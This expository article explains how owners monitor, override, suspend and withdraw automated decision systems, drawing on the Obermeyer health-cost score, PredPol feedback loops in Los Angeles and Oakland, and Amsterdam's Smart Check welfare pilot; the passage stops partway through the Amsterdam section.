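# Monitoring, overriding and stopping automated decision systems after deployment

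## Why decision systems go wrong after release, and the ways to intervene

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about cases or recommends decisions to a person. Banks use these systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to check. The software that steers a driverless car is also an automated decision system, and its cases are moments in traffic. Some systems apply rules that a programmer wrote by hand, while others, called learned systems, apply rules that their developers fitted to past examples.

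Both sorts of system can have a departure from intent, which is a gap between what a system's outputs do and what its owners meant it to do. The gap may exist at release or open up years later. Owners usually test before release, but many departures show up only in use, so monitoring, overriding and stopping a running system have become a separate subject from building one well.

### What a test score establishes

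The developer of a learned system starts from records of past cases. Each record holds some inputs, x (a patient's age, diagnoses and prescriptions, say), and a label, y, the recorded quantity that the system is to predict. The developer chooses a family of functions and has a computer search it for the function f with the smallest average error over the m training cases:

(1/m) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

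Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. A flexible enough function can bring this average close to zero by memorising the examples, which would make it useless on new ones. So the developer sets aside some of the cases, often a third, before fitting and computes the same average on those. A low error on the held-out cases shows that the function fits a pattern that extends beyond the training examples.

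Held-out cases come from the same records as the training cases, with the same years, offices and label. A good score on them is therefore evidence only that the model predicts this label well on similar cases. It doesn't show whether the label is what the owners care about, or whether next year's cases will resemble last year's.

For a system that flags cases, four counts carry most of the information in a test. Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 deserve a flag:

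| | Deserve a flag | Do not deserve a flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deserving cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of undeserving cases that it flags anyway, 95 of 950, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 135, about 30%. People who hear "80% sensitivity, 10% false positives" rarely expect that seven flags in ten are wrong, but that is what follows when few cases deserve one. With s for sensitivity, q for the false positive rate and π for the share of cases that deserve a flag, the relation is

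positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

If the same system is used in a place where only 1% of cases deserve a flag, and s and q stay the same, the share of flags that are correct drops to about 7.5%. Staff there would get about twelve false alarms for every real one, even though the software passed its test.

Many systems give a score instead of a flag, and the usual measure for scores is calibration. A score is calibrated if predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 30% of the cases with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. A score can be well calibrated for one outcome and poorly calibrated for another.

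### Where the gap comes from

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a system is trained to predict in place of what its owners care about. For example, a hospital might use spending on a patient as a proxy for how ill the patient is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for cases where the proxy is itself biased, and places the check for whether the target is an appropriate proxy in the first stage of design. Written rules can have the same flaw, since a programmer also has to pick something measurable.

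Labels that record past human judgements can be mistaken for facts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of hiring systems that predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which reflect race and gender biases. Such a system can reproduce supervisors' ratings very accurately, but its accuracy does not show whether the ratings were right.

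Data shift (a change in P(x)) occurs when the cases a system receives differ from those its developers trained it on. For example, after a clinic merges with a practice for the elderly, it applies its risk score to more elderly patients. Concept shift (a change in P(y | x)) occurs when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as when a laboratory value stops signaling danger because a new drug controls the underlying disease. People can detect data shift from the inputs alone, but they need outcome data to detect concept shift.

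In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data that it later learns from or that its owners use to judge it. Police who patrol where a system predicts crime will record more crime there, which then appears to confirm the prediction. Finally, a system's purpose can change while its software stays the same. A benefits calculator may keep applying last year's eligibility test after the legislature has replaced it, or a hospital may buy a score to decide whom to offer extra help, then also use it to decide whom to refuse.

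A decision system can go wrong without producing an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy or fairness declines. Ordinary software monitoring, which checks for crashes and slow responses, can miss this decline.

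### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented example of a proxy label comes from American health systems, which run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to pick the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained data that outsiders rarely get in full: the scores that one widely used product had produced at a large academic hospital, its inputs, the label its manufacturer had trained it on, and the patients' later medical records.

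The main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims data (diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race) to give each patient a risk score for the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatic candidates for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them. The researchers then compared each score with the patient's health in the year it forecast, counting active chronic conditions and checking laboratory values and blood pressure.

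Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory values for diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol also showed that Black patients were sicker, so the gap does not depend on how doctors code diagnoses.

To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually cite the second figure, but it needs careful interpretation because the simulation ranked patients by illnesses already recorded for the year in question, which no forecasting tool can have in advance. The figure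 is therefore better as a measure of the distortion's size than as a prediction of what a repaired product would achieve.

The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was total medical spending. At the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less spending per year. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other barriers, such as transport and the competing demands of jobs and child care, and to lower trust and different treatment within the health system. Because less was spent on equally sick Black patients, a system that predicted spending accurately would rank them too low.

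The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost as the target. The programme aims partly to save money, insurers hold excellent cost data, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used products. However, the evidence suggests that these programmes do not lower costs overall and work mainly by preventing acute crises. Illness counts are also an imperfect target, because the hospitals want to reach the patients who would benefit most and only assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

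The researchers next trained three new predictors on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and examined the top 3% of scores in the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions modestly reduced the top group's share of all spending, from 16.5% to 12.1%, and raised its share of all active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%.

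When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationally and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Both numbers were calculated from existing records, and the paper does not report what happened to any patient enrolled under a new label. It therefore shows that the ranking can improve, but not how much this would improve patients' health.

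The standard monitoring tool is a drift check, which compares recent inputs or outputs with those of a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Here the fault was present from the start, so the reference period would have contained it too. A more diligent team might have checked whether White and Black patients with the same score had the same average costs. They very nearly did. At the median score, the average was $4,995 for White patients and $5,147 for Black patients. The product would have passed checks for drift, accuracy and racial calibration, because none of them tests whether cost was the right label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The fault appears only when a team replaces cost with a measure of health, which it does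 only if it already suspects the label.

### What owners can watch

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, since they arrive with every case. A change in the average age of applicants, or a data field that is suddenly blank, shows up the same day. Outputs, such as the share of cases flagged and the spread of scores, overall and by region or group, are nearly as easy to monitor. Neither requires knowing which decisions were right, which makes monitoring easier but limits what it can show. As Naveed and colleagues note, a shift in predictions does not by itself establish that the predictions got worse. Some shifts are seasonal, and some are the system responding properly to real changes in the world. Control charts, discussed later in the case of hospital sepsis alerts, help separate real change from ordinary fluctuation.

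Outcomes are the direct evidence, but they are hard to obtain. A loan can take years to default, and often outcomes are known only for flagged cases. If the agency in the 1,000-case table investigates only the 135 cases that the system flagged, it finds 40 correct flags and 95 incorrect ones. That is enough to compute the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because the 10 missed cases are among the 865 it did not investigate. The agency could check unflagged cases at random, but a sample of 100 would contain only about one miss on average. A usable estimate would take many hundreds of checks, and the expense is hard to justify in a budget when nearly all of them find nothing wrong.

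Acting on a correct alert can also make it look like a false alarm. If a doctor treats the patient in time, the predicted collapse never happens and never appears in the records. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because an effective care programme would have improved the health measures they used to judge the score. They ran several separate tests to rule out a large effect of this kind.

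Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources. Fifteen reported missing or late outcomes as a problem, and eight offered some remedy, mostly substitute signals whose reliability is still uncertain. Only two monitored concept shift, a kind of change that cannot be established without outcomes. There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live use. These figures count publications, 39 of them tool vendors' websites. Companies may well do more than they publish, but buyers of monitoring software mostly have to rely on the seller's claims.

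Owners can also record how often staff depart from a system's recommendations, in which cases, and how long they spend on each case. These figures are ambiguous, because a falling rate of disagreement might mean either that the system has improved or that staff are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Someone has to look at individual cases to find out which.

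Complaints can reveal problems that no metric was set up to measure, because people complain about how they were treated, regardless of which label the developers chose. But people complain only if they know something happened to them. A patient whom the health score ranked too low was never offered extra care and received no refusal to appeal.

The fullest recent account of how practitioners see all this is Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

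- functionality, whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations, whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, the quality and transparency of what people get when they interact with the system
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts, meaning wide downstream effects on people

The health score is hard to place in this scheme. Functionality monitoring, the most obvious category, could have missed the problem, because a team that read "as intended" to mean "predicts cost" would have reported none. The harm fits better under large-scale impacts, where one workshop participant asked how anyone would notice that certain groups were suffering an adverse event disproportionately. Rao and colleagues found that metrics in this category are still undeveloped.

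Participants reported some technical gaps, including a shortage of reliable outcome data and difficulty detecting drift, but many of the gaps were more basic. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, called for agreed thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review, or said that the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Participants also described weak incentives to report incidents, high costs and a lack of qualified staff. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the document, lists among the open questions how often to monitor and whether the level of risk should determine how much monitoring to do. The document collects expert opinion, mainly with generative AI in mind, and does not measure how common each problem is. Even so, the complaint about missing response plans should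 worry anyone who relies on monitoring as a safeguard, because monitoring protects people only if someone acts on what it detects.

### Ways to intervene

The options differ in when they apply, how much of the system they affect and whether they can be undone. Two of them come before full use. In a silent trial, the owners run the system on live cases without acting on its outputs. Because the system doesn't affect anyone's treatment, benefits or outcomes, the trial is the best chance to fill in all four cells of the table, provided that somebody also checks the unflagged cases. A silent trial cannot show how staff respond to a flag or whether a feedback loop forms, since both require people to act on the outputs.

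A pilot is limited use of a system, with real consequences, to decide whether to expand, change or stop it. Stopping has to be a real option. If the owners cannot name a result that would make them stop, they are launching in stages, and the people in the early stages bear the risks of an experiment that does not test whether the system should be launched.

Once a system is in general use, the smallest intervention is the override, where a person replaces the system's output in a single case. Overrides work when the person has information the system lacks and the time and authority to use it, but they work badly against a fault spread thinly over thousands of cases. In the health-score study, doctors were free to use their own judgement, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically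 significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. It is hard to blame the doctors, because each saw only some of the patients and scores, and the pattern was visible only across the whole hospital.

Suspension is a reversible halt to the use of a whole system or of one function. It prevents new harm while people work out what went wrong. Decisions already made stay in force unless someone reopens them, which can take more work than the suspension itself.

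Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, suits a fault introduced by an update. It would not have fixed the health score if every earlier version had also predicted cost. After a data shift, rollback may make matters worse, because the older version was trained on examples less like the present cases. The remedy for a data shift is to retrain on recent cases, and the remedy for a bad proxy is to find a better label. Naveed and colleagues list retraining and rollback among the possible corrective actions, together with repairing the data and restricting what the system may do. They also found far more published work on detecting problems than on diagnosing or fixing them.

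Each of these halts depends on a fallback, the process or safe state that takes over when a system fails or when people override or suspend it. For a car, the fallback might be stopping at the roadside. For a benefits office, it is staff who can process claims by hand, though the office may no longer employ any. An owner without a workable fallback will hesitate to suspend even a system it knows to be faulty, so owners need to prepare the fallback while the system is working well.

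Permanent withdrawal means ending a system's use with no plan to bring it back. It makes sense when the system's purpose no longer exists, or when no available label or data would serve that purpose. In some places the law requires some of these steps, which the later section on rules covers.

### How much a clean trial proves

The length of a silent trial or pilot limits how low a failure rate it can show. If a system handles n independent cases without a serious failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such failures is about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when surgeons had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

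The derivation is short. If each case fails with probability p, the chance that none of n cases fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, allowing a 5% error, is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good above about 30 cases, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n cases with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty, but the true rate need not be close to 3/n.

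Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published surgical series that had recorded no major vascular injuries causing death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits for the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The same rule applies to software. After a pilot of 1,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures a year in a system that decides 100,000 cases annually. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the owners need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

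Even that assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Cases from the same office, data feed or fortnight tend to go wrong together, so 1,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent cases. An update that changes the system's behaviour also casts doubt on the earlier record, so a cautious owner restarts the count. The rule also counts only failures that somebody recognises as failures. If the hospital had piloted its health score on 30,000 patients and defined failure as a badly wrong cost forecast for either racial group, it could have recorded no failures and calculated a reassuringly low upper limit on the failure rate.

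## Predictive policing: recorded crime that follows the patrols

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, so that police can send patrols there. Recorded crime is a proxy label, as medical spending was in the health score. Patrols also add to the records, which can create a feedback loop.

### From crime records to patrol boxes

The best-known product was PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using in its Foothill division in 2011. Its algorithm borrows a model of earthquakes, in which each quake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. For a small area r, the expected rate of incidents at time t is

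λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in the area, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and this increase then fades at the rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, about half of the increase is gone after a week.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes how the department used the forecasts. The software used ten years of records of the type, place and time of crimes to mark high-risk boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, on a map for each 12-hour period. Officers went to these boxes when they had no calls to answer, mainly to be a visible presence.

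The formula has no term for race, which the company said "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models (The Markup, 2021). But it also has no term for how much time the police spent in each area, so ten incidents from ten patrols count the same as ten incidents from a hundred.

Police records include incidents that residents report, such as burglaries, and incidents that officers come across on patrol, such as drug deals. The second kind is recorded only where officers are present, and the first depends on whether residents trust the police enough to call them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, concluded that police records reflect a mixture of crime, policing strategy and relations between police and residents. They then tried to find out how far this mixture could mislead a forecast.

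### The Oakland simulation

To do that, they needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug offences in Oakland, California, and built a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents matching the city's demographics. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many of these residents used illegal drugs and where those users lived.

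Drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and mostly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the city. It mostly flagged squares that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

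In a second run, the researchers then let the simulated patrols change the records. They raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose above its level in the run without the extra crimes.

This was a simulation with PredPol's published algorithm, and The Markup points out that it used none of the predictions PredPol gave to police departments. The simulation also places drug offences at users' homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which contains the researchers' answers to critics, defends this on the ground that roughly 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than selling, and selling is less likely to happen near home. The defence is reasonable but not strong, since people also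 carry drugs away from home.

The feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use map. As HRDAG notes, the algorithm would make even representative records unrepresentative once patrols found extra crime in the places it targeted. The result does depend on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed and did not measure. Their second run shows that the algorithm does nothing to cancel such an increase, but it doesn't show how large the increase is in a real city.

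### The mathematics of the loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to an urn holding balls of two colours. A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for incidents on record in A, and black balls for incidents on record in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. Red sends the officer to A, black to B.
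2. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball of that district's colour.

The goal is for each district to get a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, and that a patrol in either district has a 10% chance of finding an incident. Out of 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and find 6 incidents, and 40 go to B and find 4. The records now stand at 66 and 44, still a 60/40 split. The new data seem to confirm that A has 50% more crime than B, although the two districts are identical.

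Chance moves the share around a little before it settles. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the long-run share of red is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, whose mean is the starting share. Starting from 60 red and 40 black, the share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. Starting from 600 and 400, it will settle between 57% and 63% about 19 times in 20. The more past records a department has, the closer its long-run share is likely to stay to its starting share. If the officer had chosen a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would have converged on the correct even split.

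Now suppose the true rates are 11% in A and 10% in B, so A should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52%. On average, 60 patrols in A find 6.6 incidents and 40 in B find 4. A's share of discoveries is therefore 62%, which is further from 52% than the 60% of patrols it started with. If the department set each round of patrols by the last round's discoveries alone, the ratio of A's patrols to B's would grow by 10% every round. A would have about 80% of the patrols after ten rounds and 96% after thirty.

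Ensign and colleagues proved that in the urn model, too, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the higher rate, however small the difference, even if the other district started with more patrols.

The proof concerns the long run, and the drift can be very slow. If an urn keeps every record and the rates are 11% and 10%, the number of black balls must grow roughly a thousandfold before the ratio of red to black doubles. No department would run the same software for that long. The drift is faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol, or when the rates differ more. The researchers simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls each day, using the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. One had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the other 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share went to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

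They also ran PredPol's algorithm itself for 300 simulated years, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days. The share of patrols it assigned to each area varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level.

### Correcting for where the police went

The remedy is to divide each district's discoveries by its share of the patrols. With equal rates, 6/0.6 and 4/0.4 both give 10, the number of incidents that 100 patrols would have found in either district. With unequal rates, 6.6/0.6 gives 11 and 4/0.4 gives 10. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

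Ensign and colleagues used a version that discards records at random. When the patrols split 60/40, the department keeps each discovery in A with probability 0.4 and each discovery in B with probability 0.6, which leaves an average of 2.4 from each. The department can filter the records before they reach PredPol, so it doesn't need access to the software's code. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then hovered around the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy.

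The correction divides the crimes discovered in a district by the district's share of patrols, so it cannot recover information that nobody collected. If a district gets no patrols, the calculation is zero divided by zero. If it gets 1% of them, a single discovery counts as a hundred, and the estimate becomes erratic. A department that wants to keep the correction usable has to send some patrols to places where the software predicts little crime.

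### Crimes that the public reports

Everything so far assumes that incidents reach the records only through patrols. Calls from residents arrive wherever the officer is, so they pull the urn back towards the truth. Let w be the weight of reported incidents and 1 − w the weight of discovered ones, and let a and b be the true rates in A and B. If the public reports crime in proportion to those rates, A's long-run share x solves

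x = [(1 − w)ax + wa] / [(1 − w)(ax + b(1 − x)) + w(a + b)]

The numerator is the expected addition to A's records, and the denominator is the expected addition to both areas' records. With rates of 11 and 10 and equal weights, x is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If reported crime has a tenth of the total weight, x is 62%. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights give 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. Reported crime therefore removes most of the distortion in these examples, as long as it makes up a large part of the data.

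The assumption about reporting is optimistic. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might fail if reported and discovered crime did not follow the true rates. Their model also assumes that patrols do not affect the amount of crime, but a patrol may deter the crime it was sent to find, a problem that comes up again with hospital sepsis alerts. Deterrence would weaken the loop because police would find less crime in the areas they patrol most.

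### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest objection to the simulations is that they used drug arrests, whereas most place-based systems use crimes that victims report, such as burglary and robbery. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) raised it in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They argued that any feedback loop in such a system would send patrols towards the places where residents call for help. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's algorithm, so they were defending their own work, but their point is a good one, and the equation above supports it.

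They also had field data from a randomised trial in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, which covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes drawn by either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. The officers did not know which. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

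For the 2018 paper, the researchers compared arrests across the three divisions. Counting only Black, Latino and white people, Black and Latino people made up 86.2% of arrests on analyst days and 86.6% on algorithm days. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial mix (P = 0.70), and total arrests did not rise.

Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled. Added up across the divisions, and with one division's figures adjusted for an unequal number of days, the counts were:

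| Arrests inside the boxes | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Again the racial proportions did not differ significantly (P = 0.40), though with so few arrests the trial could easily have missed a moderate change. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling of arrests to the much higher amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Still, a test of proportions cannot detect a doubling of arrests for every group, and someone who lives near a box might reasonably care about the number of arrests as well.

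The trial compared PredPol's maps with analysts' maps, so it can show whether replacing one with the other is likely to change who gets arrested. For these crimes, it seems to make little difference. The trial can't show whether the analysts' maps were fair, because it had no days without a map and no outside measure of offending. The researchers acknowledge that if the LAPD arrested Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending under both conditions, the trial would not reveal it. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

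The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so incidents that officers recorded on any day were available for both kinds of map afterwards. A loop that built up over months would have affected both groups. The researchers limited their conclusion to the system they tested and wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that use arrests or crimes whose enforcement depends on police discretion.

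### An audit without reliable patrol hours

By 2018 PredPol was available throughout the LAPD, and residents' groups were objecting to it. That August the civilian Board of Police Commissioners told its inspector general to review the department's data-driven programmes. The inspector general's office reported in March 2019. Its main difficulty with PredPol was that nobody could say how long officers had spent in the boxes.

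The department counted patrol hours in the boxes using codes that officers entered when they arrived and left, and separately using location signals from their cars. For one year in the Devonshire division, the codes gave 3,877 hours and the location signals gave 901. In Harbor, the codes gave 9 hours and the location signals gave 373. The code-based system's citywide figures showed a 41% rise in patrol time in the boxes from 2017 to 2018 and a 3% fall in vehicle crime, but the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from them.

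The problem also affects any attempt to correct for patrol shares. Devonshire received about 430 times as many hours as Harbor according to the officers' codes, but about 2.4 times as many according to the cars' signals. A department that divided discoveries by these figures would get very different crime rates depending on which system it used. The LAPD was using PredPol for vehicle crime, much of which the public reports. It therefore needed the correction less than a department forecasting drug offences would, but it still needed to know the hours to find out whether the patrols worked.

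The car signals for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and many were probably cars driving past. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility. The inspector general concluded that PredPol's effect on residents seemed limited, but had no data linking the boxes to what officers did there. The review did not break down the boxes by residents' race or test for a feedback loop. It recommended reconciling the two sets of hours, keeping police facilities out of the boxes, publishing regular results and seeking independent evaluations.

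The same review covered Operation LASER, which included a list of "chronic offenders" for officers to seek out. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, violent-crime arrests and similar entries, plus one point for each "quality police contact", which staff said meant an interview card that mentioned a gun. This created a feedback loop around individuals instead of districts, because being listed made further contacts more likely and those contacts raised the score. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reported that the department ended LASER in April 2019.

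PredPol continued for another year. On 15 April 2020 Police Chief Michel Moore ordered an immediate end to its use in a memo, citing the city's finances during the pandemic. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) quotes the order and notes that Moore denied acting on activists' concerns. He cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), though a year earlier the inspector general had found that the department was getting the software free. Nine years of use therefore ended without an official answer on whether PredPol reduced crime or treated neighbourhoods fairly, and the budget decision set no standard for the next product. Santa Cruz, also in California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing outright, the Los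 Angeles Times reported.

### The European ban on predicting offenders

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, when they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. Evans and Nance put the maximum penalty for breaking the Act's prohibitions at 7% of a company's global annual turnover. The ban covers police forces and private firms that act for them, but not systems used only for national security.

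The word "solely" narrows the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The Act instead classes such software as high-risk, which brings other requirements, covered in the later section on rules. Other factors can also take a system outside the ban, but under the European Commission's guidelines they must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a token extra input should not be enough. LASER would have been hard to classify because its points came partly from recorded arrests, which are verifiable, but it used them to guess at future conduct rather than to investigate a particular crime.

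PredPol would have been an easy case, because the Commission's guidelines place forecasts about areas outside the ban unless, as the law firm Freshfields notes, someone uses the location data to profile a person. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 5(1)(d) differently. On the Commission's reading, though, a European police force in 2026 can still send patrols wherever its own past patrols found crime, and the article does not require it to correct the records first.

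## Amsterdam's welfare screening: a pilot that ended the project

Smart Check was a machine-learning system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Amsterdam was far more careful with it than Los Angeles had been with PredPol. The city started designing it in 2019, tested it for bias, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and gave it up the same year. The city also shared the code and test results with journalists, so outsiders can follow what happened at each stage.

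### The scandals that came before

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the whole government resigned in 2021. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

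Rotterdam had a risk model for people already on welfare. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it ranked them partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. City officials said they had never run code to test whether it flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The Pulitzer Center article credits a 2023 investigation with forcing Rotterdam to suspend the model. However, Versluis's *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (2025) dates the model's use to 2017–2021, so the city had probably stopped using it before then.

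### How Smart Check scored an application

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The city intended Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

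The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. In its simplest form it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where p is the score, b is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to the training data. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefit applications and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

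The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, gives the example of a fraud model that uses postcodes but no data on migration background. The model can still treat people of different ethnic backgrounds differently, because they are unevenly spread across the Netherlands.

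Leaving out such inputs does not correct flaws in the label the model is trained to predict. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using staff judgements of whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The records also covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

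### Experts approved, recipients objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, including people on benefits. After several meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

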